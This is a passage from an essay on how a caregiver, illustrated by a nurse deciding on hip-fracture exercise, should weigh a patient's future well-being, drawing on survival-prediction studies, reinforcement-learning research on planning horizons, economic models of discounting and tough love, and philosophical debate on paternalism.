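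In the systematic review, which covers 4,511 estimates from 17 studies, most errors were overestimates, but some groups of clinicians underestimated survival. The gap between median predicted and median actual survival ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long. A later study, *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, found almost the same pattern as in Chicago, with 18 per cent of predictions accurate and 59 per cent too optimistic. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, a synthesis of research, finds no sign that newer studies report better accuracy than older ones.

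Clinicians do better when they can answer with a probability. Stone, Chu and colleagues collected forecasts for 1,833 people with incurable cancer in England and Wales (*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, 2022). When clinicians had to choose among narrow bands of survival time, mostly a week or two wide, doctors were right 32 per cent of the time and nurses 34 per cent. But when doctors estimated each patient's chance of surviving for 60 days, their estimates averaged 43.1 per cent, and 43.2 per cent of patients survived that long. These estimates also separated patients who died soon from those who lived longer, which a matching average alone would not show.

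The doctors' survival predictions were less accurate further ahead. Their error score, where 0 is perfect, rose from 0.07 at one week to 0.183 at 60 days. Part of that increase arose because most patients survive a week, which makes one-week survival easier to predict. Compared with giving every patient the same average chance of survival, the doctors' predictions reduced the error by about two-fifths at one week and a quarter at 60 days, so they were still useful at the later date.

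The nurse also needs probabilities for her objective, because she can weight each week by the chance that he will be alive then. A range can serve the same purpose. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists how long 90, 50 and 10 per cent of patients like theirs would live. The estimates were well calibrated, and 10 per cent of patients died sooner than the worst-case figure. With three such figures, the nurse could at least see whether 15 weeks lay near the middle of the range or outside it.

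### Forecasting life with a disability

She also has to predict how good the later weeks will be, and the 4 units a week she expects if he walks badly may be too low. Healthy people often expect life with a disability to be worse than disabled people report. A man who imagines limping may think about stairs and forget that he will still have friends, meals and football on television. He may also find new pleasures he cannot picture yet. But some of the gap may come from how people use the rating scale. After years of limping, a man who rates his day at 8 out of 10 may have a more modest idea of what a 10 is. The nurse has reason to raise her estimate only for the part of the gap that reflects real adaptation.

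If he quickly adapted and the benefit fell to 5 units a week, exercise would need more than 24 weeks to outweigh the pain, instead of 15. If he adapted completely, it would never make up for the pain. A nurse who overlooks adaptation may therefore press him too hard. For a man with thirty years to live, though, exercise would be worth the pain unless she were almost completely wrong about the benefit, since a lasting gain of even a tenth of a unit a week adds up to about 155 units.

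People adapt to some losses and not to others. Someone who has trouble walking might get used to a stick, so that walking badly reduces their well-being less as time passes. If they would never get used to constant pain, a single discount rate chosen to reflect that adaptation would undervalue lasting relief from the pain.

### When a shorter plan gives a better result

A caregiver with no time preference may still do better with a short plan if she has to infer cause and effect from sparse records. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this for computer programs in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the *evaluation discount factor*, which is part of the goal and is used to measure how well the program really does, from the *planning discount factor*, which the program uses while it searches for a policy. The program estimates from data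 how each action changes its situation, treats those estimates as true, and chooses the policy that looks best.

Planning with a lower discount factor than the goal specifies can produce a policy that does better on the original, longer-run goal when the estimates come from little data. If the estimates are perfect, it cannot improve the policy and may make it worse.

The reason is *overfitting*, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Suppose a nurse compares 200 treatment plans using the records of ten patients. One plan will probably look excellent by luck, which is less likely if she compares only five. A lower planning factor similarly reduces the number of policies that could be ranked best. At a factor of 0 the program takes the largest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can be ranked best, even if the program's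 predictions about what happens next are wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising the factor never removes a policy from the set that could be ranked best. In a problem with ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 policies, and at factors close enough to 1 at least 256 of them could be ranked best.

They also derive an upper limit on how much the program can lose by following its chosen policy instead of the best one:

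R(γₑ − γ)/[(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²]·√[ln(2SAP/d)/(2n)]

Here γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ the planning factor and R the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, P is the number of policies that could be best, and n is the number of times the program has observed each action in each situation. The limit holds with probability 1 − d. The term before the plus sign is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The term after it is the loss from bad estimates, which rises with γ and falls as n grows, so a longer horizon works better when there is more data.

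The limit is very loose. When the program plans at 0.99 in a problem of the size just described, with an evaluation factor of 0.99 and ten observations of each action, the limit is over a hundred times larger than any possible loss. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the program between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, even though the evaluation factor was 0.99.

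That figure does not apply to rehabilitation. It comes from random problems in which each action could lead to half of all the situations, so a good situation was seldom many steps away. None of these problems involved anything like six painful weeks before a lasting benefit. In the hip example, an agent using a weekly discount factor of 0.65 would recommend rest to every patient, however strong the evidence for exercise.

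Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning factor by cross-validation. The program uses part of the data to compute a policy for each of several factors, then tests each policy on the rest of the data, using the evaluation factor. In their tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every sample size. A hospital could do the same, but if its records stop four months after discharge, it cannot learn from them whether a plan helps patients five years later.

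### Where the short plan fails

Later work is less favourable to the lower discount factor. Rathnam and colleagues prove that it has the same effect on the chosen policy as blending the estimate of what follows each action with one forecast shared by all actions. The program then plans as if its choices mattered less than the data suggest. With a discount factor of 0.99 in the goal and 0.9 in planning, the effect is like adding 100 imaginary patients to the records of a treatment that 1,000 people have had, but only one to the records of a treatment that ten people have had. The imaginary patients all fare as the shared forecast predicts. The treatment with ten patients therefore gets fewer imaginary patients, although it is the one that needs caution. Rathnam and colleagues got better results by adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action.

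Restricting a program to simpler policies, or making it act at random more often, can also limit overfitting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that each method helped up to a point and then did harm. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) found that the benefit of a lower discount factor depends strongly on the amount and distribution of the data.

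A short horizon may also help when an agent cannot observe its situation clearly. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart. The longest horizon did best with accurate sensors, a shorter one could do better when the sensors were slightly noisy, and no horizon worked when they were very noisy.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules out a lower discount factor for long tasks with few rewards along the way. The man's exercises are such a task.

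### Estimating what comes after the plan

A nurse who stops counting the man's well-being after six weeks is assuming that his condition at the end of the sixth week is worth nothing. She can plan those weeks in detail and still add a rough estimate for the time after. In the hip example, she only needs to know whether he will live for more than nine weeks after the course. If he has thirty years left, exercise would still be right even if her estimate of the benefit were 170 times too high.

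Robotics researchers use the same method. A program plans a few steps, scores the position it would reach, takes one step, and plans again from what it then observes. In tests of one such program, *HaM-World* (2026) found that the best horizon was 6 to 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the program's usual six steps.

The estimate at the end has to be good, however. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reached 94 per cent of nearby goals but only 26 per cent of distant ones. It reached 98 per cent of both when it scored positions by how long the rest of the journey would take. With another version of the model that predicted less accurately, the planner reached only 34 per cent of goals using the same kind of score, against 70 per cent using a simpler measure of distance. These were simulated movements,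 and a patient's recovery is much harder to score. A nurse who used walking speed at six weeks as her estimate would need evidence that it predicts how the patient will live afterwards.

### Trials and reversible steps

She can also find out more before committing him to the whole course. In a time-limited trial of treatment, the clinician and the patient agree beforehand how long to try it and what would be a reason to stop. Suppose two weeks of exercise would show whether it will work for him, and he loses 6 units during the trial. He then continues if the exercises are working and otherwise stops and rests. Over 52 weeks, the trial is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds 0.075, whereas the full course needed about 0.20. Over 26 weeks, the threshold falls from 0.45 to about 0.21. The trial's advantage is smaller if the early signs are unreliable, and it disappears if nobody is willing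 to stop.

A caregiver with a very short horizon would never propose the trial, because she would count its downsides but not the benefit of what she learned. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated diagnosis task. At a discount factor of 0.99, a program that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher than one that planned only for reward. At 0.9, which gives a shorter horizon, the two programs behaved identically.

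When a trial isn't possible, she can still give some preference to steps that he can undo. Suppose an operation and a brace are each equally likely to raise or lower his well-being by 2 units a week for the next 46 weeks. The operation is permanent, so its expected value is zero. If the brace makes him worse, he can take it off after four weeks and lose 8 units instead of 92, so the brace's expected value is 42. An operation with better odds could still be the right choice if its expected value were above 42.

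The effects of rest may be hard to reverse. He can always start exercising next week, but he loses muscle while he waits, and he may find it as hard to recover as Dorothy Twigg did after her stays in hospital.

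## Whether to adopt or correct the person's own impatience

The nurse has to decide what to do about her patients' own discount rates. Suppose two men, Tom and Frank, have the same broken hip and the same prospects as the man in the story, and each has exactly a year to live. Tom gives every later week half the weight of the present one, so he has a present bias but otherwise treats his future evenly. Frank has no present bias but discounts at a constant factor of 0.9 a week. The nurse weights every week equally. She can adopt each man's discounting as it is, remove only the present bias, or replace his weights with her own.

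| What the nurse does with the patient's discounting | Advice for Tom | Advice for Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it as it is | Start next week | Rest |
| Removes only the present bias | Start now | Rest |
| Replaces it with her own | Start now | Start now |

Removing the present bias is enough to get Tom out of bed, but it doesn't change Frank's choice, because his impatience is consistent. To recommend exercise to Frank, the nurse has to rely on her own view that later well-being counts equally, which Frank rejects.

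Hardly anyone accepts a very young child's discounting as it is. A newborn cries for food all the time, and its parents don't always give in. Economists have modeled how far parents continue to correct their children's impatience after infancy.

### Altruism and tough love

The usual starting point is a model that Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed in 1974, in which a parent cares about her own consumption and about her child's utility, calculated with the child's own discount factor. In *Tough Love and Intergenerational Altruism*, Bhatt and Ogaki (2012) instead have the parent evaluate the child's life with a constant, high discount factor of her own. They also assume that low consumption in childhood makes the child more patient later.

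A working paper of the same title, Bhatt and Ogaki (2008), sets out both models. The child lives through childhood, working life and retirement, and consumes C₁, C₂ and C₃. The parent makes a transfer T in childhood only, and the child cannot borrow, so C₁ = y₁ + T, where y₁ is the child's own early income. In the Barro–Becker model, the parent chooses T to maximise

η·v(yₚ − T) + (1 − η)·[u(C₁) + δ·u(C₂) + δ²·u(C₃)]

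Here yₚ is the parent's income, v and u are the parent's and the child's utility from consumption, η is the weight the parent puts on herself, and δ is the child's discount factor. Later, the child divides his working income y₂ between spending while he works and saving for retirement. He maximises u(C₂) + δ·u(C₃), where C₃ = R·(y₂ − C₂) and R is the return on savings.

The child spends the whole transfer in childhood, so the transfer does not affect C₂ or C₃. The parent therefore compares only her own consumption with the child's consumption now, and δ does not affect her decision. If the child falls in with lazy friends and becomes less patient, she still gives him the same amount.

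In the tough-love model, the parent maximises

η·v(yₚ − T) + (1 − η)·[u(C₁) + D·u(C₂) + D²·u(C₃)]

where D is her own discount factor for the child's life. The child still divides his income by his own factor, which is now δ(C₁) and falls as C₁ rises. The transfer therefore affects his later saving. A generous parent spoils him a little, he saves less for retirement, and she minds this more than he does.

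This model has no closed-form solution, so Bhatt and Ogaki solved it numerically. They set D at 1, η at 0.5, R at 1.2, both of the child's incomes at 3 and the parent's at 5. They used δ = 1/(1 + a·C₁), so a higher *a* means a less patient child. With these numbers the Barro–Becker parent always gives 1, which leaves her and the child with 4 each.

| Impatience parameter a | Barro–Becker transfer | Tough-love transfer | Child's discount factor under tough love |
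|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.497 | 0.36 |

The Barro–Becker and tough-love models make different predictions here only because the child cannot borrow. If he could borrow and lend freely, a Barro–Becker model with suitable settings would give the same predictions.

The tough-love parent is not purely benevolent, however. When *a* is 0.5, cutting the transfer from 1 to 0.497 lowers the child's consumption in childhood by half a unit. It raises his discount factor only from 0.33 to 0.36, and his consumption in retirement from about 1.12 to 1.17. By the parent's own patient standard, his lifetime utility falls slightly, from about −4.28 to −4.33. (Utility is always negative in this simulation, so closer to zero is better.) She prefers the cut because she also enjoys the money she keeps. With these settings, a parent who cared only about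 the child would give more than 1. If spoiling had a stronger effect on patience, the cut might be good for him, but a designer who copied this model would also copy the parent's financial interest in being strict.

Bhatt and Ogaki also tested each of their two changes separately. If the parent uses a high discount factor but her transfers don't affect the child's patience, she behaves exactly like the Barro–Becker parent, because disagreeing with the child's impatience makes no difference to a transfer he will spend at once.

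If her transfers do affect his patience but she adopts whatever discount factor he ends up with, the transfer rises from 1.43 to 2.37 and then falls to 1.99 as *a* goes from 0.01 to 0.15 to 0.5. She gives so much because the numbers are negative. Every later period lowers the total, so she can raise it by spoiling the child until he hardly counts his later life. On a scale with positive numbers, she would instead have a reason to make him more patient. An agent that adopts a person's discounting and can also change it may therefore do best by its own measure by changing the person, and the direction of the change depends on where the designer puts zero.

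The claim that consuming less makes people more patient is uncertain, and Bhatt and Ogaki review studies with conflicting results. One American study found that richer people are more patient, but patient people also tend to become rich. An analysis of Indian villages found no relationship. Experiments with rats, and one with people that accounted for the effect of patience on wealth, suggested that wealth reduces patience. There may also be gentler ways to teach patience than reducing consumption. In 1965, Albert Bandura and Walter Mischel found that children who had preferred immediate rewards became more willing to wait after they watched a patient adult.

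### What parents do about impatience

Surveys suggest that caregivers partly apply their own discounting. Horioka, Kamesaka and colleagues, in *Time Discounting and Intergenerational Altruism*, asked more than 10,000 Americans and Japanese to imagine a five-year-old with a painful but harmless fever. A medicine would cure it but slightly weaken the child's immune system at the age of 50. Even if the illness lasted a month, 54.4 per cent of the Americans and 34.4 per cent of the Japanese said they would withhold the medicine. People who were more impatient about their own money were less likely to withhold it, but only by about 2 or 3 percentage points for each unit on an index of impatience (slightly more than a standard deviation).

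Withholding the medicine, which Horioka and colleagues call "tough love", doesn't necessarily serve the child's lifetime well-being. A month of pain could easily be worse than a slight weakness 45 years later, even to a parent who weights all times equally.

In *Parental Paternalism and Patience*, Kiessling, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) studied 610 families in rural Bangladesh with children aged 6 to 16. Parents and children divided stars, which stood for real payments, between an earlier and a later date. On one sheet, for example, they could have four stars today, eight in a month, or a mixture. Both groups had a present bias of about 0.81, meaning they gave everything after the present about four-fifths of its normal weight.

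The parents then guessed what their children had chosen and said what they would choose for them. On average they guessed the children's present bias correctly, and their own choices for the children would have removed about half of it. Fifty-five per cent were willing to pay to overrule the child. So most of these parents tried to correct only part of the bias, and they held the children to a more patient standard than they applied to themselves. Those who paid were more likely to believe that patience matters for success and that they knew better than the child.

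Children whose parents would pay to overrule them were less present-biased, even after Kiessling and colleagues accounted for the parents' own preferences. Interference may have taught the children patience. But the researchers did not randomly assign parents to interfere, so the families may have differed in other ways.

A parent who wants a more patient child can try to change the child's preferences or restrict his choices. *Parenting with Style* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2017) models this choice. Parents in the model are both altruistic, meaning they care about the child's well-being as he sees it, and paternalistic, which for patience means they care more about his future than he does. A *permissive* parent lets the child follow his inclinations, an *authoritarian* one restricts his choices, and an *authoritative* one tries to shape his preferences so that he chooses well on his own. Restricting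 his choices keeps him from discovering his talents, while shaping his preferences takes effort and makes his childhood less pleasant.

In the model, the best parenting style depends on how much impatience harms the child. If hard work at school makes little difference to his income, a parent loses little by being permissive. Doepke and Zilibotti compared this prediction with surveys from rich countries, classifying parents by the qualities they most wanted children to learn. Where earnings were more unequal, fewer parents were permissive (a correlation of −0.63) and more were authoritative (0.72). Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about why parents choose as they do. In American data, children of authoritative parents had higher grades than children whose parents were neither supportive nor strict, but Doepke and Zilibotti do not claim that the parenting caused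 the difference.

Parents can also pay a child to act patiently, for example by making his allowance depend on homework. In *Parenting with Patience*, Del Boca, Flinn and colleagues (2024) model such a reward as getting the child to study as much as his parents want, though the quick gratification may make him less patient afterwards. They estimate that it lowers his expected later discount factor by 3 to 7 percentage points, with a larger effect on older children. A teenager rewarded for studying may therefore study more this year but less once the rewards stop.

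That estimate depends heavily on the model. The main data cover 248 American families and don't measure anyone's patience, so Del Boca and colleagues took discount factors from other surveys. Their only evidence that a family used rewards was whether the child's allowance depended on schoolwork. Families with older children and better-educated parents used such rewards less often. In the model, this is partly because rewards harm patience, but those children may just have needed less encouragement. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test several of their assumptions. They have begun to analyse a survey of 400 Italian parents, in which parents' judgments of their child's patience had almost no relationship to the child's grades.

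Parents may have less influence on patience than any of these models assume. In a student thesis, *The Intergenerational Transmission of Time Preferences*, Kampel (2026) finds that when a mother is one standard deviation more patient, her child is only 0.07 standard deviations more patient. For fathers, the figure is 0.085.

### Judging a present-biased adult

A parent can hope that her child will come to share her patience, but Tom is an adult, so the nurse needs another reason to put his long-run weights above his present ones. *Who Are I* (2021) illustrates this kind of conflict with an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Some people would prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but very few would prefer one apple in a year to two in a year and a day. If an observer asks these people whether one apple or two a day later would be better for them, the answer depends on when he asks.

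In "Doing It Now or Later", O'Donoghue and Rabin take the answer people give from a distance as their standard. They imagine an extra period before the first, in which the person has nothing to decide and so no present temptation, and they judge his later conduct by the weights he would give to later periods then. Tom's weights would all be equal, so by this standard he should start at once.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a more cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. They leave the options unranked if the person's choices conflict.

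By Tom's weights today, starting at once is worth 35.5 units, starting next week 36 and starting in two weeks 35. A week ago he would have preferred starting today to either delay. So Bernheim and Rangel's test does not rank starting now against waiting one week, but it does rank starting now above any longer delay and above never starting. Tom, however, keeps putting off the start by one more week. The test does not rank any single postponement below starting at once, but it does rank the year of rest they add up to below it.

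In *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* (2015), Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo object to the long-run standard. They argue that a conflict between a person's preferences doesn't show which of them are his true ones, and that the patient self has no special authority. Requiring Tom to be consistent does not favour patience, because he could become consistent either by giving all weeks equal weight or by halving the weight again with each further week, in which case he would rest for the remainder of his life.

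A defender of the long-run standard can reply that Tom takes the patient view of any given week except during that week. Whitman and Rizzo need not accept that a majority of his selves should win, since the outvoted self is the one who has to do the exercises. Tom may also have underestimated beforehand how much they would hurt.

*Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner* (Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, 2023) describes a 2018 proposal by the economists Feng and Ke, who treat a person's successive selves as if they were different people. A planner has to follow the selves' preferences only when they all agree. Feng and Ke show that she must then be more patient than every individual in the group, because later selves give full weight to weeks that earlier selves discount. This supports the long-run standard only for someone who already thinks that Tom's later selves should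 have a say today.

Some people side with their own patient view by making it hard to change their minds later, as Laibson's savers do. But they usually make these commitments while they hold that view, so the commitments cannot settle whether it should have authority over their impatient one.

The nurse can often avoid the dispute by correcting a mistaken forecast. Tom keeps wrongly expecting to start next week. Even by his own impatient weights, starting now is far better than never starting, and the nurse can tell him so without asking him to care more about the future. If he foresaw his later choices correctly, he would delay by at most a week, so nearly all of his potential loss comes from the false belief rather than from the bias that Whitman and Rizzo defend.

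Bernheim and Rangel also let an observer set aside choices people make when they misunderstand their options. The nurse should apply this to the more patient view as well. If Tom planned his exercises before he knew what they were like and wants to stop after three weeks, he may have learned something his plan left out.

A strong enough bias toward the present produces a conflict even when the forecast is accurate. Suppose all 18 units of discomfort came in the first week and Tom gave later weeks only 15 per cent of the weight he gave the present one. He would prefer starting to resting when he considered it in advance, but would always prefer resting when the time came to start. The nurse would have to choose which preference to follow, and she could not settle that from the facts or from Tom's choices.

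### Several people with different discount rates

Someone who cares for more than one person can become inconsistent even if everyone in her care is consistent. Suppose Frank shares a room with Joe, who discounts at a constant factor of 0.5 a week. A volunteer can take both men out this week, which will give each 10 units of well-being, or somewhere better next week, which will give each 14. Frank would wait, because the later trip is worth 12.6 to him now, but Joe would go now, because the later trip is worth only 7 to him. Each would make the same choice between similar trips next month.

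The nurse wants to respect both men's discounting equally, so she averages their weights.

| Weeks of delay | Frank's weight | Joe's weight | Average | Discount rate over the past week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 24% |

Her discount rate falls with delay towards Frank's, which is about 11 per cent. If the trips are this week and next, she compares 10 with 9.8 and takes the men out now. If both trips are a week further off, she compares 7 with 7.42 and decides to wait for the better one, but a week later she changes her mind. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that averaging different constant discount factors always produces present bias, as *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) explains.

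She also becomes inconsistent if she is caring for one man and doesn't know whether his discount factor is 0.9 or 0.5. If she were unsure about his risk of death instead, she could learn about it from his survival and so keep her plans consistent. But she learns nothing about his patience from a week in which nothing happens.

The nurse's plans change because she gives the two men equal weight afresh every week. When she plans three weeks ahead, Frank has 85 per cent of the combined weight, since Joe hardly cares about anything so distant. When that week arrives, each man has half. Hayashi and colleagues work through a similar case in which a planner divides a fixed amount between two people in every period. If the nurse divided an hour of help a week this way, she would give each man 30 minutes this week and plan to give Frank 39 minutes and Joe 21 next week. But next week she would plan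 again and give them 30 minutes each.

She could keep to her plans by letting Frank's and Joe's influence shift over time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) shows that a group's preferences can stay consistent if the weights on its members change in the right way. Here Frank would have 64 per cent of the influence after one week, and Joe would have less than 0.3 per cent after ten weeks. This is fair if Joe's discounting today determines how much his later self counts, though Joe will probably disagree in ten weeks.

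The nurse could instead use one constant discount factor for both men. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) gives a foundation for taking the geometric average of people's discount factors, which for 0.9 and 0.5 is about 0.67 a week. Its argument concerns single rewards at known dates, and the average can give bad results for longer plans. Suppose a plan gives each man 4.8 units now, takes 14 from him next week and gives him 10 the week after. By their own discount factors, Frank and Joe each gain 0.3. By the averaged factor, each loses about 0.1, so the nurse would refuse a plan that both men want.

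No other constant discount factor avoids the problem entirely. Stéphane Zuber proved, as did Jackson and Yariv, that a planner who uses a constant factor and always accepts what everybody prefers must be following one person's preferences. Some economists accept this and look for a fair way to choose that person, such as taking the one with the median discount factor. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) instead keeps everyone's rate and uses Strotz's remedy of consistent planning.

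The nurse can avoid much of this by deciding separately for each man where possible, since Joe's impatience need not affect Frank's exercises. For decisions they share, such as the outing, she could weight every week equally for both men. Her plans would then stay consistent, but she would be replacing both men's own discounting even though neither has present bias. Removing only present bias works for one patient at a time, but it doesn't settle how she should choose for several at once.

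Caregivers can also disagree with each other about how to discount. In Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, policy makers with different discount factors each give some weight to how the others will judge matters in the next period. They are "non-paternalistic" in the sense that they respect one another's judgement, not that they follow the wishes of the people they serve. Over long delays, their views mix repeatedly until they all discount at the same rate.

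If two parents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per period each gave the other's view as much weight as their own, they would both discount their child's distant future at a factor of 0.7. If each gave the other's view only 1 per cent of the weight, the shared factor would be 0.89, close to the patient parent's 0.9. This is because the impatient parent's own weights on future periods shrink so quickly that even a small share of the patient parent's view soon dominates. But the parents would agree only about the distant future, and could still disagree about nearer decisions, such as whether the child should go to the dentist this month.

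## When a caregiver may override a present wish

Suppose the nurse has settled every question so far. She gives all the man's weeks equal weight, her forecasts are good, and exercise comes out about 3,000 units ahead over the thirty years he has left. If he still says no, her judgement about what is best for him does not give her permission to impose it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) says that one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, does so without his consent, and does so only because she believes it will improve his welfare or otherwise promote his good. The planning horizon affects only that belief. A nurse who looks thirty years ahead may have better grounds for thinking that exercise will help the man than one who looks a month ahead.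 But if she drags him out of bed, she interferes with him just as much and still acts without his consent.

The conditions also help classify what she might do short of force. If she describes next winter to him and he changes his mind, she has not interfered. If she falsely tells him that the pain will stop after two days, she has, because Dworkin counts lying as interference. If she makes him get up because the ward needs his bed, she is coercing him for other people's benefit, which requires a different justification. Dworkin also describes a less clear case, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it isn't obvious that moving her own pills limits his liberty.

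### Soft and hard paternalism

A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice may be uninformed or involuntary. Dworkin illustrates this with an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody nearby speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding him even if he knows.

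If the man with the broken hip refuses his exercises because he thinks they will break the bone again, he is like the man who doesn't know about the bridge, and the nurse can insist that he listen to her explanation. If he understands the facts and still refuses, a soft paternalist lets him refuse.

Dworkin separately distinguishes means from ends. A weak paternalist overrules only choices that defeat the person's own aims, while a strong paternalist will also overrule the aims. Tom always means to start exercising next week, so he is defeating his own aim and a weak paternalist could step in. Frank cares little about later weeks, so only a strong paternalist could make him exercise.

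Frank's refusal is voluntary despite his impatience, because he knows what will happen to him and has decided with that in mind. If a nurse could treat a high discount rate as a defect in a patient's choice, she could overrule anyone who cared less about the future than she did, and soft paternalism would no longer protect patients from her.

### Mill and Feinberg against hard paternalism

Mill held that only harm to others justifies using power over an adult against his will. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, finds two main arguments for this in *On Liberty*. The first is that people develop their abilities by forming their own opinions and acting on them. The second is that outsiders who interfere are often wrong about what is good for a person, who usually knows himself better than they do.

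These arguments have exceptions. As Wilkinson points out, a person can't learn from a fatal mistake. An outsider is also sometimes plainly right. Gerald Dworkin, in his earlier essay *Paternalism*, concludes that arguments from consequences establish only a presumption against interference. But he finds a second kind of argument in Mill, based on the value of free choice itself. Mill wrote that a man's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if another would have made him happier.

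Even someone who values free choice above all else can accept some interference. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose all their later freedom. Looking further ahead strengthens the case for interfering here, but only to protect the person's later freedom, not his comfort. A man who rests now and walks badly later will have fewer places he can go, but he will be as able as ever to run his own life.

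In *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg argues that others may step in to inform someone or point out a fault in his reasoning, but must respect his choice if it is then voluntary. One defence of this position, which Arneson (1998) explains in *Paternalism*, is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are good. If a patient has such a right, a nurse has no more authority over his body when the benefit would last thirty years than when it would last thirty days.

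### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. If someone were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, she would grab his arm even if he refused to believe her warning. She thinks many ordinary choices are similar, because people reason badly in predictable ways. Telling them the facts often doesn't help, since someone can know that smoking is dangerous without really grasping it. Conly would therefore ban cigarettes. She rejects Feinberg's line because voluntariness and understanding come in degrees. She thinks interference is acceptable whenever it does more good than harm, counting the distress it causes.

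She also asks why people accept seat-belt laws, which prevent immediate injuries, but resist equally firm action against cancers that take years to appear. A temporally neutral caregiver should agree that the cancer matters no less because it is delayed. But the delay gives the nurse time to try other things first, such as asking her patient again tomorrow, whereas a driver cannot reconsider after a crash.

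Conly's argument gives the nurse little authority. She wants elected governments to pass general laws and does not want individuals to interfere with one another. Legislators can debate smoking laws when they are not craving a cigarette, and voters can remove them from office. She also relies heavily on the idea that coercion helps people reach goals they already have, which fits Tom much better than Frank.

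### Whether a longer horizon favours interference

Controlling people can also harm them in the long run, because someone who never makes decisions may become worse at making them. Conly replies, following Aristotle, that people get better at choosing well by making good choices, even under guidance. This may be true of a child who does her homework with a parent beside her, but it is less likely to be true of a man whom two nurses push through his exercises. He gets no practice in deciding to do them, and nobody will push him once he is at home.

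Suppose that forcing the man to exercise leaves him worse off every week after the course, because he trusts doctors less or has lost confidence in his own judgement. The table compares forcing him to exercise with letting him rest.

| Lasting cost of force, in units a week | Gain from force over 1 year | Gain from force over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 1,010 |
| 1 | 28 | 496 |
| 2 | −18 | −18 |
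| 3 | −64 | −532 |

Better walking is worth 2 units a week. A longer horizon strengthens the case for force if the lasting harm from force is less than that, and weakens it if the harm is greater. A few weeks of rough treatment probably don't reduce anyone's well-being by 2 units a week for life, but years in which someone else makes every decision might.

The table makes force look better than it should, however, because the nurse can try to persuade him instead of leaving him to rest. Suppose she is sure to succeed within two weeks. The delay loses him 4 units, however long he lives. If he has a year left, force is worse than persuasion once its lasting harm exceeds about 0.09 units a week. A longer horizon favours persuasion here because the harm has more time to add up. If he has thirty years left, 0.003 units a week is enough. If persuasion has only an even chance of success, and he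 otherwise rests for good, force does better over a year unless its lasting harm exceeds about 0.85 units a week. The nurse therefore needs to know how likely she is to persuade him at least as much as how long he will live.

These figures cover one patient, but a ward that forces people to exercise may also frighten others away from treatment. Arneson mentions the more general argument that a policy of allowing paternalism may do more harm in the long run than strictly refusing it, even if some individual acts of interference do good.

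Derek Parfit's view of persons leads more directly from a long horizon to interference. He thought that great imprudence could be immoral, and so that we ought to prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Wilkinson applies this to patients who refuse treatment. He argues that the case for overruling a patient gets stronger as the psychological links between the patient now and the later self who will suffer get weaker. A harm thirty years away can therefore give more reason to interfere than the same harm next week.

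Wilkinson does not think this would justify forcing major treatment on anyone. Nobody would compel a man to give part of his liver to his dying brother, so doctors should not operate on a man against his will for the sake of his later self. Wilkinson would allow less intrusive steps, such as declining to provide a treatment that would harm the later self.

He acknowledges that his principle may, strangely, give doctors more reason to prevent a choice that would leave a patient alive but disabled than one that would kill the patient, because a patient who dies has no later self to suffer. Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, objects that the principle contradicts itself when both options could harm a future self. For example, if a patient might suffer decades of pain with or without an operation, the principle would call for preventing both choices, which a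 doctor could not do.

### Four grounds for refusing a request

Christian's four possible grounds for refusing a request do not all justify the same actions. A carer's own aims can justify withholding help, but a nurse who dislikes smoking may decline to fetch a patient's cigarettes without being entitled to take them away. Christian sees a communal version of this ground in language models, which typically decline to help with bombs or fraud because their training reflects the preferences of people other than the user. Mill could accept such refusals, since they protect others. If a parent's aim is just that her child should not get an electric shock, she is already relying on a view about what is good for the child.

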